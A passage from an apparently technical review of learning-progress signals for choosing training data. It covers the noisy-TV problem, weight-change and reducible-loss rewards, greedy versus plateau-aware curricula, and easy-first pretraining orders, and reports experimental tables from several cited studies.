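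Their own method trains a small extra network to predict how much error will remain in each cell after an update, and subtracts that prediction from the current error. The network combines information from many visits, and its estimate for the random cells came within 5 per cent of the true noise level by step 400. A simpler version keeps a running average for each cell instead. With this version, the agent reached an error of 1.91 although it spent only 32.0 per cent of late training in the learnable half, almost the same share as with the improvement reward. Time spent on learnable data therefore doesn't explain all of the differences in the table.

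### A testbed with noisy, drifting and constant targets

Linke and colleagues designed a set of problems for which they could work out in advance roughly what a scheduler should choose. At each step, a bandit algorithm picks one of several targets and observes one number from it. Each target has its own predictor with a single parameter w, an estimate of the target's mean. The predictor moves w towards the observed number c:

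w ← w + α(c − w)

Here α is the predictor's step size. The aim is a low average error across all the targets, measured against their true means, which the algorithm never sees.

The first problem has four targets. One is a constant between −50 and 50. Two are distractors, which produce random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The fourth is a drifter, whose mean changes at every time step by a random amount with variance 0.1, whether or not the algorithm picks it. A good scheduler would soon drop the constant target, then the distractors once their estimates are close to zero, and spend most of the 50,000 steps on the drifter.

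In the second problem, the targets swap roles without warning after 50,000 steps, and two of them drift from then on. The third problem has eight targets: two constant, three noisy, two drifting, and one that stays still for about 200 steps at a time and then jumps by about 10. The scheduler has to keep returning to the drifting and jumping targets at different rates.

Linke and colleagues tested 14 rewards in more than 50,000 combinations of settings for the reward, the predictors and the bandit algorithm, and ran each combination 200 times. They left four rewards out of the results for performing poorly, including the absolute prediction error, which in this testbed equals the length of the gradient.

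They ran the problems with two kinds of predictor. One has a fixed step size, α. The other uses Autostep, an algorithm that raises α when successive errors have the same sign and lowers it when the sign keeps changing. The table shows which targets the scheduler came to favour under the best settings for eight of the rewards. The figures are root mean squared errors.

| Reward | Four targets, fixed step size | Four targets, Autostep | Eight targets, Autostep |
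|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Distractors | Highest error (0.292) | Not tested |
| Average recent error | Drifter | Nearly uniform | Noisy targets, later the jumping one |
| Average recent error divided by its standard deviation | Drifter | Drifter (0.109) | The right three, but the jumping one too often |
| Change in average error between two windows | Drifter, but not in every run | Nearly uniform (0.124) | Increasingly the jumping one |
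| Variance of the prediction | Drifter | Drifter | Almost only the jumping one; worse than uniform |
| Change in that variance | Drifter | Drifter (0.110) | Reasonable, after too much of the jumping one |
| Bayesian surprise (approximate) | Too often the distractors | Drifter | Almost only the jumping one; worse than uniform |
| Weight change (how far w moves) | Too often the distractors | Drifter (0.108) | The right three; lowest error |

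One of the two remaining rewards compared successive errors and led to nearly uniform choices on the first problem. The other measured changes in α and did no better than uniform sampling on the eight targets.

Of these rewards, the change in average error is the closest to the one Oudeyer and colleagues gave their robots, but Linke and colleagues took its absolute value, so a rise in error counted as much as a fall. With fixed step sizes, the scheduler favoured the drifter under only one of twelve window settings, which used two windows of about 1,000 draws, offset by 100 draws. With most of the shorter windows, it chose uniformly or preferred the distractors, as one would expect if the differences were mostly chance. With a second bandit algorithm, it never favoured the drifter.

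The reward also guided choices better when the predictors learned slowly. In the second problem, a step size of 0.0078 gave sensible choices and an error of 0.650, while a step size of 0.25 gave uniform choices and an error of 0.300. A fast predictor follows the drifter so closely that its error stays low and steady, leaving the reward no change to measure. Training on the drifter is still useful, because the error would rise without it. True learning progress is the difference the training makes, so it includes that benefit, but comparing errors before and after training misses it. The same could happen with fixed data if a model forgets. Its loss on a domain may be flat only because it keeps training on that domain.

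The choice of predictor mattered more than the choice of reward. On the first problem, Autostep cut the error roughly in half across the rewards. With Autostep, the error was 0.108 when the reward was weight change and 0.124 when it was the window-based reward, which led to nearly uniform choices.

### Rewarding the amount of learning

Linke and colleagues conclude from these results that a scheduler can simply reward the amount of learning, meaning how much a predictor changes, provided that each predictor stops changing when it can make no more progress. They call such a predictor introspective.

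The condition is essential because weight change equals α|c − w|, the step size times the absolute error. If α never changes, weight change is proportional to prediction error and leads to the noisy television problem. With α at 0.25, one of the values in their tests, a distractor's predictor moves by about 0.21 per draw, and this never declines. The drifter's predictor moves by only about 0.10 per draw if the algorithm picks the drifter every time. This figure grows when the algorithm picks the drifter less often, because the mean wanders further between draws. But it reaches 0.21 only if the algorithm picks the drifter once every five steps, which is less often than uniform sampling would.

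With Autostep, weight change scores all three kinds of target correctly. Errors on a distractor keep changing sign, so the step size α falls, and the weight change falls with it. The constant target keeps a high α, but its error goes to zero, so its weight change does too. The drifting target produces runs of errors with the same sign, so both α and the weight change stay high. However, Autostep needs many draws to detect that errors are changing sign, and the scheduler spent longer on the distractors than it did under the best rewards with fixed step sizes.

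The theoretical case for weight change starts from Bayesian surprise, another name for the divergence defined earlier as information gain: how far an outcome c shifts the learner's distribution p_t(θ) over parameter values. Linke and colleagues reserve the term information gain for the mutual information I(C, Θ), which measures how much an outcome C is expected to reveal about the parameters Θ. They restate a well-known theorem:

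I(C, Θ) = E[KL(p_{t+1} ‖ p_t)]

Information gain is the average Bayesian surprise over the possible outcomes. To prove this, start with mutual information, which is the average of log [p(c, θ) / (p(c) p_t(θ))]. Since p(c, θ) equals p(c) p(θ | c) by the definition of conditional probability, p(c) cancels and leaves log [p(θ | c) / p_t(θ)]. Here p(θ | c) is the updated distribution p_{t+1}, so averaging over θ gives the divergence, and averaging over c gives the theorem. The average over c has to use the learner's own predictions. Linke and colleagues use the true distribution of outcomes instead, so the average surprise can exceed the mutual information if the learner's predictions are wrong.

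If the learner's distribution is Gaussian with a fixed variance σ², the surprise simplifies to

KL(p_{t+1} ‖ p_t) = (w_{t+1} − w_t)² / 2σ²

so a larger weight change means a larger surprise. This is the link between weight change and information gain, and it depends on the learner updating as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian with no prior knowledge estimates a fixed mean by averaging all the observations, which amounts to a step size of 1/n on the nth draw. By the hundredth draw, a distractor moves this estimate by only about 0.008.

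Linke and colleagues also argue that the predictor should correct for noise. If a program can detect that a predictor is only adjusting to noise, the predictor can use the same information to adjust less, and the reward needs no correction. This suited their predictors, which each had one parameter and one target. A language model uses largely the same parameters for every domain, so training on one domain changes the predictions for others, and the size of the change doesn't show which predictions improved. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022) used the weight-change reward for agents that learn many predictions with changing targets, and found it effective there.

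### Do ordinary optimisers adapt the step size in the right direction?

Linke and colleagues suggest that the idea could scale up with Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks that adjusts the step size for each parameter. They also mention, without figures, that RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, performed similarly to Autostep. Thomas Degris, a co-author of the paper, later published evidence against relying on such optimisers.

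RMSProp divides the step size by the typical size of recent gradients. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, tested it on a single drifting number observed with noise of variance 1. If the drift has variance s per step, the best step size is

α* = (−s + √(s² + 4s)) / 2

This is 0 when nothing drifts, 0.27 for s = 0.1 and 0.91 for s = 9. Faster drift calls for larger steps, but it also produces larger errors, so RMSProp shortens its steps when it should lengthen them.

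In their other test, a predictor had 20 inputs, of which only five mattered, and the correct weights for those five occasionally changed sign. A good optimiser would keep large steps for the five and small steps for the rest. RMSProp and Adam gave every input nearly the same step size and did slightly worse than ordinary gradient descent with one fixed step size. IDBD, a 1992 algorithm that Autostep builds on, learned which inputs mattered and did as well as a version set in advance to ignore the others. *MetaOptimize* (2024) likewise states that RMSProp and Adam do not optimise the effective step size.

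When the reward is weight change, the choice of optimizer matters. RMSProp divides each error by the typical error, so noise moves the parameter about as far as drift does, and the movement never dies away. It is therefore hard to see why RMSProp would have given results like Autostep's. Adam also averages recent gradients, which partly cancels the noise. With the common averaging constant of 0.9, this shrinks updates from pure noise to about a quarter of their former size.

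IDBD is not a ready replacement. Its inventor derived it for linear regression, and it has its own setting that controls how fast the step sizes change. When Degris and colleagues varied the scale of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, the best value of that setting shifted by five orders of magnitude.

### A second network that predicts the old error

Hou and colleagues keep the learner as it is and improve the measurement. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the agent's next observation. An error model predicts how wrong the dynamics model would have been in the same situation before its latest update. The reward is the difference:

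r = g(o, a) − ε(o′)

Here o is the current observation, a is the action and o′ is the next observation. The term ε(o′) is the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on o′, and g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the same quantity before the update. The error model learns from a queue of roughly the last 100 errors.

When the data is noise, the current error should vary around the level the error model predicts, so positive and negative rewards cancel on average. The algorithm also computes the reward before the dynamics model trains on o′, which avoids the variance term in prediction gain. Individual rewards still vary, and they cancel on average only after the error model has learned the noise level.

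Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, the divergence that Linke and colleagues call Bayesian surprise. If the relation were monotone, data with a higher information gain would always earn a higher reward. Their first theorem proves the weaker bound mentioned earlier, that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant c. It also shows that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero. The converse holds if different errors always imply different likelihoods.

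In a small example that satisfies the theorem, the reward is higher for the less informative of two data sets. Suppose a learner gives hypothesis A a probability of 90 per cent and hypothesis B 10 per cent. The first data set is e³ (about 20) times more likely under B, so it raises the probability of B to 69 per cent, an information gain of 1.0. The second is e⁴⁰ times more likely under A, which the learner already thought likely, so the gain is only 0.1. The theorem's reward is the log-likelihood of the data under the best hypothesis minus the average log-likelihood under the learner's original beliefs, all divided by c. Leaving out c, the reward is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the first data set and 0.1 × 40 = 4 for the second.

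The theorem also assumes independent Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere. A maze with a television in one room breaks that assumption because the noise is concentrated in one place. The algorithm also differs from the theorem in how it averages the old error. The theorem averages it over possible parameter values, whereas the error model averages it over recent observations of a single model. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems are hard to extend beyond the Gaussian case and rely on experiments for other cases.

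Their second theorem is meant to show that the averaging is necessary. It states that a reward based on the error of a single earlier parameter setting could be negative even when the learner had gained information. The proof needs an earlier setting that fits the data better than the trained model, but Hou and colleagues recommend treating the trained model as the setting with the highest likelihood, which no other setting can exceed. Averaging still matters for the lower bound, because if the single earlier setting were the best-fitting one, the reward would be zero even though the information gain was positive.

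The first experiment used MNIST images of handwritten digits. After a 0, the next image was always the same 0, and after a 1, it was a random digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both cases fell to zero after about 150 steps. The method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and gave the two cases different rewards until then. A method that rewards observations unlike earlier ones kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

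The second experiment used a three-room maze with 2,176 places. Hou and colleagues ran three versions, one without noise, one with a wall showing random pixels, and one with a random photograph that appeared whenever the agent stood idle. Learning Progress Monitoring covered the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, the method that rewards unfamiliar observations covered the most, 1,276, but Learning Progress Monitoring was close behind, since its published average implies about 1,269.

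Learning Progress Monitoring had a larger disadvantage without noise in a test with a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. It covered 76.5 per cent of the possible states, while four of the six other methods covered between 82 and 91 per cent. When one action produced random observations, its coverage fell to 67.0 per cent. The next best method, which rewards disagreement among several models, fell from 91.2 to 61.0 per cent. The 6-point lead is uncertain because Hou and colleagues did only five runs and the standard deviation for their own method was 14.6 points.

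Hou and colleagues tested Learning Progress Monitoring on three Atari games, each with and without noise, and it had the highest score in four of the six cases. Adding noise lowered its score by 3.9 per cent on *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent on *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3 per cent on *Ms. Pac-Man*. The method with the best score on *Space Invaders* without noise scored zero with noise. The noise in these games was random photographs, which replaced the screen only when the agent chose to do nothing. The agents also earned the game's own points, so they had a reason to avoid idling whatever their progress reward was.

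## When do these signals favour easy data, and when is that a mistake?

A scheduler can choose badly even when the data contain no noise and it measures progress perfectly. If it always trains on the task that is improving fastest, it takes the quick gains first. Whether that wastes training depends largely on the shape of the learning curves.

### The strategic student

Lopes and Oudeyer (2012), in *The Strategic Student Approach for Life-Long Exploration and Learning*, imagined a student with limited time to study several topics, who wants the highest mean score. They worked out conditions under which the student should study easier topics before harder ones. For more general cases, they proposed a bandit algorithm that estimates learning progress as the student learns and approximates the best schedule.

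The greedy student, who always studies whatever will raise the score most in the next hour, does best if each topic has diminishing returns, so that every hour on it adds less than the hour before, and if studying one topic doesn't affect the others. A ten-hour plan collects ten of the gains available across all topics, so it can't do better than the ten largest. The greedy student collects those ten, because within each topic the larger gains come first. This works for any number of hours, so the student doesn't need to know when the exam is.

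*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, links the problem to submodular optimisation, the mathematics of choosing items with diminishing returns. Greedy choices are close to optimal there, but only if the student knows the gains in advance. Otherwise, the student has to keep trying every topic, as a bandit algorithm does. The survey also notes that with very little time, the best plan may skip some topics completely.

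Rao (2026), in *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation*, proves the continuous version. Let f_i(x_i) be the level of skill i after x_i hours of practice and w_i its importance. With diminishing returns, there is a single best way to divide the time, and it satisfies

w_i f_i′(x_i) = λ for every skill that gets practice

w_i f_i′(0) ≤ λ for every skill that gets none

Spending one more minute on any practised skill then adds the same amount, λ, to the total, and spending it on any other skill adds at most λ. If a minute on some skill added more, the learner could raise the total by moving time to that skill.

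The advice is the opposite when returns accelerate. Rao shows that if several identical skills each improve faster the more one practises them, all the time should go to one of them. Real learning curves often combine both shapes, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end, so a greedy scheduler may never get past the slow start.

### A skill that starts slowly

Suppose a model has ten units of training to divide between two skills, each with a starting loss of 1. Each unit of training on skill A halves its loss. The loss on skill B stays at 1 for the first four units of training on that skill and drops to 0.1 on the fifth.

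| Allocation | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: ten units to A | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 |
| Nine to A, one to B | 0.002 | 1 | 1.002 |
| Five to each | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.131 |
| Ten to B | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The greedy scheduler never trains B, because even the tenth unit on A reduces the loss by about 0.001, while the first unit on B doesn't reduce it at all. Trying B once doesn't help either, since the scheduler would see no improvement and return to A. The last five units on A reduce the loss by only 0.03 in total. Spending those five units on B would have reduced it by 0.9.

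Whether ignoring B is a mistake also depends on the budget. With five units in total, ignoring B is correct, because using all five on A leaves a total loss of 1.03, while using them all on B leaves 1.1. With six or more units, B is worth learning.

An even split is the best possible allocation here, but only because half the budget is enough to get B past its plateau. If there were instead three skills like B and no A, sharing ten units equally would give each skill three and a third, and the model would learn nothing. In Rao's analysis of identical skills, the right number to practise follows from the average gain per unit, f(x)/x. For a skill like B, this average peaks at 0.18 with five units, so the best plan gives two of the skills five units each and the third none.

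Many schedulers protect slow tasks with a sampling floor, a minimum share of the draws for every task. If B gets 10 per cent of the draws, it receives its fifth unit after an average of 50 units of training. The chance that this happens within the first ten units is about 1 in 600. If A and B share the 10 per cent equally, the average wait doubles to 100 units. With Graves and colleagues' floor of 1 in 400, the average would be 2,000 units.

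The signal for B becomes positive only on that fifth unit, when further training on B no longer helps. All the useful training on B therefore comes from the floor. If B's loss fell over many units after the plateau, the signal could speed up the later part of that training.

### When easy tasks lead to hard ones

Skills are rarely independent, and that can count for or against a greedy scheduler. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, write the value of one unit of training on task m as the sum of three terms. In simplified notation,

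value(m) = w(m) G(m, m) + Σ w(m′) G(m, m′) + F(m)

Here G(m, m′) is the immediate improvement on task m′ from training on m, and the sum covers all tasks other than m. F(m) is the total weighted improvement from later training if the scheduler trains on m now and chooses perfectly afterwards.

A greedy scheduler estimates only G(m, m) when it follows each task's own progress. Pappalardo and colleagues give three conditions that together make this sufficient: all tasks are equally important, training on one has no immediate effect on the others, and it doesn't change what later training can achieve. The strategic student shows that the third condition is stricter than necessary, because under diminishing returns an hour on a topic makes the next hour less valuable, yet the greedy student still does best. A plateau also breaks the third condition, and this does harm because the first four units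 on skill B have no immediate value but bring the drop closer. The scheduler also has to estimate G(m, m) from past progress, which gives it no basis for choosing among tasks that haven't yet improved.

Easy tasks can still lead to harder ones. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity and learning*, describe a robot on a baby's play mat that followed its own learning progress. It typically began with random movements, then directed actions at objects, and then focused on the actions that worked on each object. Nobody had programmed this order, and it differed in some runs. The robot chose activities partly at random, so it could return to one on which it had earlier made no progress.

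Pappalardo and colleagues tested how well such a signal works for learning one difficult goal. They defined 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. Their baseline scheduler sampled goals by the recent change in success rate, weighted by each goal's importance. When only one goal counted, progress on the others scored zero, so the scheduler sampled those others equally often until the agent improved at the target.

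Their own scheduler also uses a language model to predict, before training starts, which goals would help with which others. It weights progress on a goal by the goal's own importance plus the importance of the unsolved goals it leads to. It also gives the agent some practice on goals where it has had little success so far, once the agent has mastered the goals that the language model lists as signs of readiness. The table shows the average success rate on three of the four targets after about 1.5 billion steps in the game, over five runs.

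| Target goal | Practising only the target | Progress on the target | Progress plus the language model's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both schedulers finished at a similar level, but the one with the language model got there sooner. Results varied widely from run to run.

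Every scheduler, including the baseline, reserved at least 4 of each 64 draws (about 6 per cent) for the target. That was not enough for the baseline to succeed on the wood or furnace goals. In the best run on the wood goal, the new scheduler spent much of its time on collecting smaller amounts and switched to 64 pieces as the agent became reliable at the smaller amounts. Most of the benefit came from knowing which easy goals lead to the target. When Pappalardo and colleagues shuffled the goal labels in the language model's graph, some runs still succeeded on the dungeon and furnace goals, but in those runs the shuffled graph happened to give a high value to a real prerequisite.

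When all 256 goals counted equally, the baseline beat both uniform sampling and a scheduler that chose goals of intermediate difficulty. For an agent limited to the game's basic actions, the language model's judgements made some improvements happen sooner but hardly changed the final result. They made a lasting difference for an agent that could reuse behaviour it had learned for other goals, whose average success rate was 31.3 per cent with the judgements and 25.5 per cent without them. Taking the quick gains first therefore worked well when every goal counted, but failed on targets that required particular earlier skills.

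### Following the direction of change

Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, built a signal that doesn't use the loss directly. It asks how strongly an example affects the parameters that are already moving in a consistent direction. The program keeps a running average of past gradients, known as momentum:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

With β at 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand batches. Gradients from noise point in varying directions and largely cancel out, while those from a learnable pattern add up. The score of an example x is

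score(x) = (1/√d) Σ_i |g_i m_i| / s_i, with s_i = max(v_i, α²q_i)

Here d is the number of parameters and g_i is the example's gradient for parameter i. Dividing by s_i puts parameters with very different gradients on a common scale. The divisor s_i is v_i, the running average of the squared gradient, unless v_i is very small. In that case, s_i is a small multiple of q_i, the average squared parameter.

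Gradient prediction gain multiplies the example's gradient by itself, so noise always scores highly. Gradient-momentum coupling removes that source of bias by multiplying the example's gradient by the momentum, an average of earlier gradients. But it takes the absolute value of the product for each parameter, so positive and negative products can't cancel, and a noisy example still gets a positive score as long as the momentum isn't zero.

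Blad and colleagues tested the signal on two sets of images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. They sorted the ten classes of each set into four groups containing one, two, three and four classes. In the curriculum test, they gave each image a fixed random label from its own group, so a picture of a cat might always be labelled a dog. A classifier can learn such labels only by memorising them, which is harder in the larger groups. In the noise test, they drew a new label from the same group every time an image appeared, so a classifier could predict only the label's group. A small network chose what to train on, with a penalty for concentrating on too few options. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

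In the curriculum test on CIFAR-10, the scheduler that followed prediction error turned to the four-class group first, then the groups with three, two and one. With gradient-momentum coupling, the order was one, two, four, three. The four-class group started with a higher loss than the three-class group, but its loss fell faster, so the signal was tracking the speed of improvement rather than difficulty. In a repeat with different classes in each group, the two-class group was easy at first but hard to finish learning. The scheduler trained on it a little early on, left it, and returned from about epoch 35, when the other groups had stopped improving.

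The next table gives the area under the curve of average loss during training, relative to uniform sampling. Lower is better because it means the loss fell faster.

| Signal | Curriculum, MNIST | Curriculum, CIFAR-10 | Noise, MNIST | Noise, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prediction error | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Gradient-momentum coupling | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
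| Squared length of the gradient | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Change in loss between epochs | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Gradient-momentum coupling avoided the damage that noise did to prediction error, but it gave almost no advantage over uniform sampling. It sampled the noisy groups about equally and the clean group slightly less, because the clean group's gradients vanished once the classifier learned it. On the MNIST curriculum, which had no label noise, prediction error did even better, although it favours the hardest group first.

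The last row of the table is the plain measure of progress, which is the absolute change in a group's average loss between the last two epochs, divided by the number of examples the group received. It ranked the CIFAR-10 groups in the same order as gradient-momentum coupling did. However, the loss changes varied so much that the scheduler's choices swung back and forth, and the model learned more slowly than with uniform sampling.

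Gradient-momentum coupling showed its clearest benefit in mazes where an agent has to pass through two, three, four or six rooms to reach a goal. Blad and colleagues took the method that predicts features learned from the agent's own actions, which Burda and colleagues had also tested with the television, and changed only the reward, from prediction error to gradient-momentum coupling. They ran each version 50 times. The advantage of gradient-momentum coupling grew with the number of rooms. With six rooms, the agent rewarded for it still solved the maze, while the agent rewarded for prediction error did hardly better than one with no curiosity.

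The agent sees only what is in front of it, so turning reveals things it could not have predicted. When the reward was prediction error, the agent in the six-room maze spent the great majority of its steps turning. The result is good evidence that the progress signal resists this kind of noise. It does little to show whether quick gains should come first, and Blad and colleagues tested no other progress signal in the mazes.

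### When the loss misleads in either direction

Skill B's loss stays flat for four units even though the training is useful. Neural networks can plateau like this for much longer. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small network on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with remainders, using half of all possible equations. The network got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps. But it showed very little sign of having learned the rule on the equations it had not seen before 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right.

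A scheduler that used the training loss would have dropped this task after about a thousandth of the necessary training. Measuring progress on unseen equations would probably not have prevented this, because that score also hardly moved for about the first 100,000 steps. The networks in this experiment saw the same few thousand equations repeatedly. Language models usually go through most of their pretraining data once, which makes a long gap between memorising and generalising less likely, though they can still plateau on particular skills.

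Blad and colleagues cite such plateaus as a reason to measure changes in the parameters rather than in the loss. They acknowledge that their experiments don't test this idea, because both kinds of signal ranked the groups in the same order.

Loss can also fall quickly when the model has learned nothing useful, as in the curriculum test with scrambled labels. Blad and colleagues measured the loss on the same fixed labels that the classifier had trained on, so beyond telling the groups apart, a lower loss mostly meant better memorising. A new picture of a cat would have no correct label within its group to predict. Their signal does not distinguish useful learning from memorisation, which they consider a limit it shares with prediction error.

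Surface cues produce a less obvious version of the problem. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier given only the second sentence was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. People writing contradictions had often used words such as "nobody" and "no", which the classifier could use without comparing the sentences.

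That study did not use a scheduler, but one that rewards learning progress would favour its data, because a model's loss falls quickly while it learns the cue. Self-prediction gain would not expose the problem, because a fresh pair from the same collection contains the same cues. The same could happen in instruction tuning if a dataset has a fixed answer format, since the model can lower its loss by learning the format before it learns to answer the questions. To detect either shortcut, the scheduler would have to measure progress on test data with the cue or format removed.

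### Easy-first orders in pretraining

Starting with easy data has advantages. On Graves and colleagues' repeat-copy task, as in Craftax, a model trained only on the hardest target learned nothing. It is less clear whether language models benefit from starting with easy text, because even a random sample of web text contains plenty of it.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. All runs used the same text samples, either in random order or sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by verb variety. The largest model was trained only on the random and verb-variety orders. All three measures correlated with the models' average loss on a sample (0.62 to 0.76), so they are a reasonable guide to how difficult a sample is for a model.

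The order of the data mostly affected how steady training was, and mostly in small models. Elgaar and Amiri tracked the gradient noise scale, V/‖ḡ‖², which is the variance of the gradient divided by the squared length of its average. The same ratio determines the relative bias in prediction gain. It was higher under random order in models of 14 to 70 million parameters. In models of up to 160 million, random order also led to abrupt late changes in the layer that produces word probabilities, a sign that the layer had reached the limits of its capacity. At 410 million parameters the differences were smaller. Elgaar and Amiri also fitted a statistical model of training stages to measurements of the networks' weights, and found that the networks went through the same stages under every order but spent different lengths of time in them.

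When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb order in a small model, much of the order's accuracy advantage disappeared. This rules out the explanation that any sorting helps, but it doesn't show that difficulty is the cause, because sorting by these scores also changes when the model trains on each source. The frequency order, for example, puts more computer code early and more general web text late. The samples with low scores are often code and structured data, which most people wouldn't consider easy to read.

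Other studies have had mixed results. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, found that easy-first orders sped up the early and middle parts of training. Lasting gains, of up to 3.5 per cent, came from using an easy-first order as a warm-up before switching to random sampling. Elgaar and Amiri cite earlier work in which ordering data by linguistic measures helped less as models grew, and other work in which larger models gained from an order based on estimated learnability.

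All these orders were fixed before training began, so they eventually reached the hard samples, however slowly the model improved on them. A scheduler that follows learning progress can instead keep returning to easy data for as long as the loss on it falls fastest.

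## Why do these signals pick redundant data, and does a reference model help?

A scheduler that avoids noise and doesn't get stuck on easy data can still choose the same material many times. Loss level and reducible loss both fall once the model has learned an example, so they steer a scheduler away from repeating what the model already knows. But they score each example separately, so near-copies of something the model hasn't learned yet can all score high and fill a batch.

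### Nine copies in a batch

Suppose a scheduler has to pick nine examples. Nine candidates are near-copies of one web page and score 2.0 each. Nine others have nothing in common and score 1.5 each. The top nine are all copies, with a combined score of 18. But if learning one copy lowers the scores of the other eight to 0.2 each, the nine copies are worth only 2.0 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.6. One copy and eight distinct examples would be worth 2.0 + 8 × 1.5 = 14.

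This calculation assumes that the model fully learns whatever it trains on, but one training step teaches it much less. Suppose each step lowers the copies' score by 1 per cent and the scheduler rescores everything before the next step. If copies keep appearing among the candidates, they fill the batch for 29 steps, after which the distinct examples score higher and the scheduler picks those instead. Most of the computation in those 29 steps is wasted, because averaging nine identical gradients gives the same update as using one. If the scheduler scores the data only once, before training, the copies keep their rank however well the model has learned them.

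### From held-out loss to reducible loss

Mindermann and colleagues call their method reducible holdout loss selection. Its derivation, outlined earlier, starts from the goal of picking the example (x, y) that would most reduce the loss on a held-out set H. If D is the data the model has trained on so far, Bayes' rule gives

log p(H | D, (x, y)) = log p(H | D) + log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D)

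where p(H | ·) is the probability of the held-out labels given their inputs. The derivation assumes that an input without its label reveals nothing about other labels. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the best example is the one with the highest value of

L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; D, H)

This is the loss of a model trained on D minus the loss of a model trained on both D and H. The closest practical version Mindermann and colleagues tried was an ensemble of five networks, trained to convergence after every selection. They then simplified it in stages and measured how much the ranking of examples changed, using the rank correlation with the ensemble's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

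| Simplification, added to those above it | Rank correlation with the ensemble |
|---|---|
| One network instead of five | 0.75 |
| One gradient step per batch instead of training to convergence | 0.76 |
| A reference model that never trains on the selected data | 0.63 |
| A smaller reference model | 0.51 |

The result is the formula for reducible loss given earlier, L(x, θ) − L(x, θ_ref). Its agreement with the ensemble is only moderate, although some of the drop in agreement occurs because models that select different data become less similar. The test used an easy task, recognising handwritten digits, with 10 per cent of the labels switched at random.

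Freezing the reference model saves computation and also improved the results. If the reference model trains on the selected data too, training on a mislabelled image lowers both models' losses on it, so the difference between them can stay large and the scheduler may pick the image again. With a frozen reference model, only the current model's loss falls, so the score falls too. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 20 per cent of the labels corrupted, the frozen version reached 88.6 per cent accuracy and the updated version 86.1.

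### Results on noisy and already learned data

The next table shows how many passes through the data each method needed to reach a target accuracy, with its final accuracy in brackets. One column gives results for ranking examples by high current loss alone, and another for ranking them by low reference loss alone. Clothing-1M contains over a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabeled.

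| Data and target accuracy | Uniform sampling | High current loss | Low reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M, 69% | 30 (70%) | Never (65%) | Never (48%) | 2 (72%) |
| CIFAR-10, 87.5% | Never (87%) | 129 (90%) | Never (60%) | 65 (91%) |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, 85% | Never (85%) | Never (28%) | Never (62%) | 49 (91%) |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical), 80% | Never (76%) | Never (78%) | Never (69%) | 39 (80%) |

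Both losses in the formula matter. Selecting by current loss alone works on clean photographs but fails badly once some labels are wrong, because mislabeled examples have the highest loss. Using only the reference loss avoids those examples but keeps selecting ones the model has already learned.

To measure redundancy, Mindermann and colleagues counted how many of the selected images the model already classified correctly. Reducible loss selected fewer of these than uniform sampling did, but so did current loss and gradient length. A scheduler therefore doesn't need a reference model to skip what the model has already learned. The reference model helps by keeping out noise. The count doesn't include near-copies that the model hasn't learned yet.

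### Weak and mismatched reference models

Mindermann and colleagues found that a weak reference model sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one. The weak model had 21 times fewer parameters than the main model, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.5 percentage points lower. A reference model only has to identify labels that other data can't predict, which is easier than classifying every image correctly.

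Training the reference model on different data is riskier. Suppose it was trained on almost no code and has a loss of 3.5 on a code file, while the current model's loss is 3.0. The reducible loss is then −0.5, so the scheduler treats the file like noise, even if more training could bring the loss down to 1.0. Mindermann and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they removed 94 per cent of the images in 80 of 100 classes. The reference model had a higher loss on the rare classes, so the scheduler selected them somewhat less often than uniform sampling did. That is appropriate if those classes are as rare in the test data as in the training data, but not if every class matters equally.

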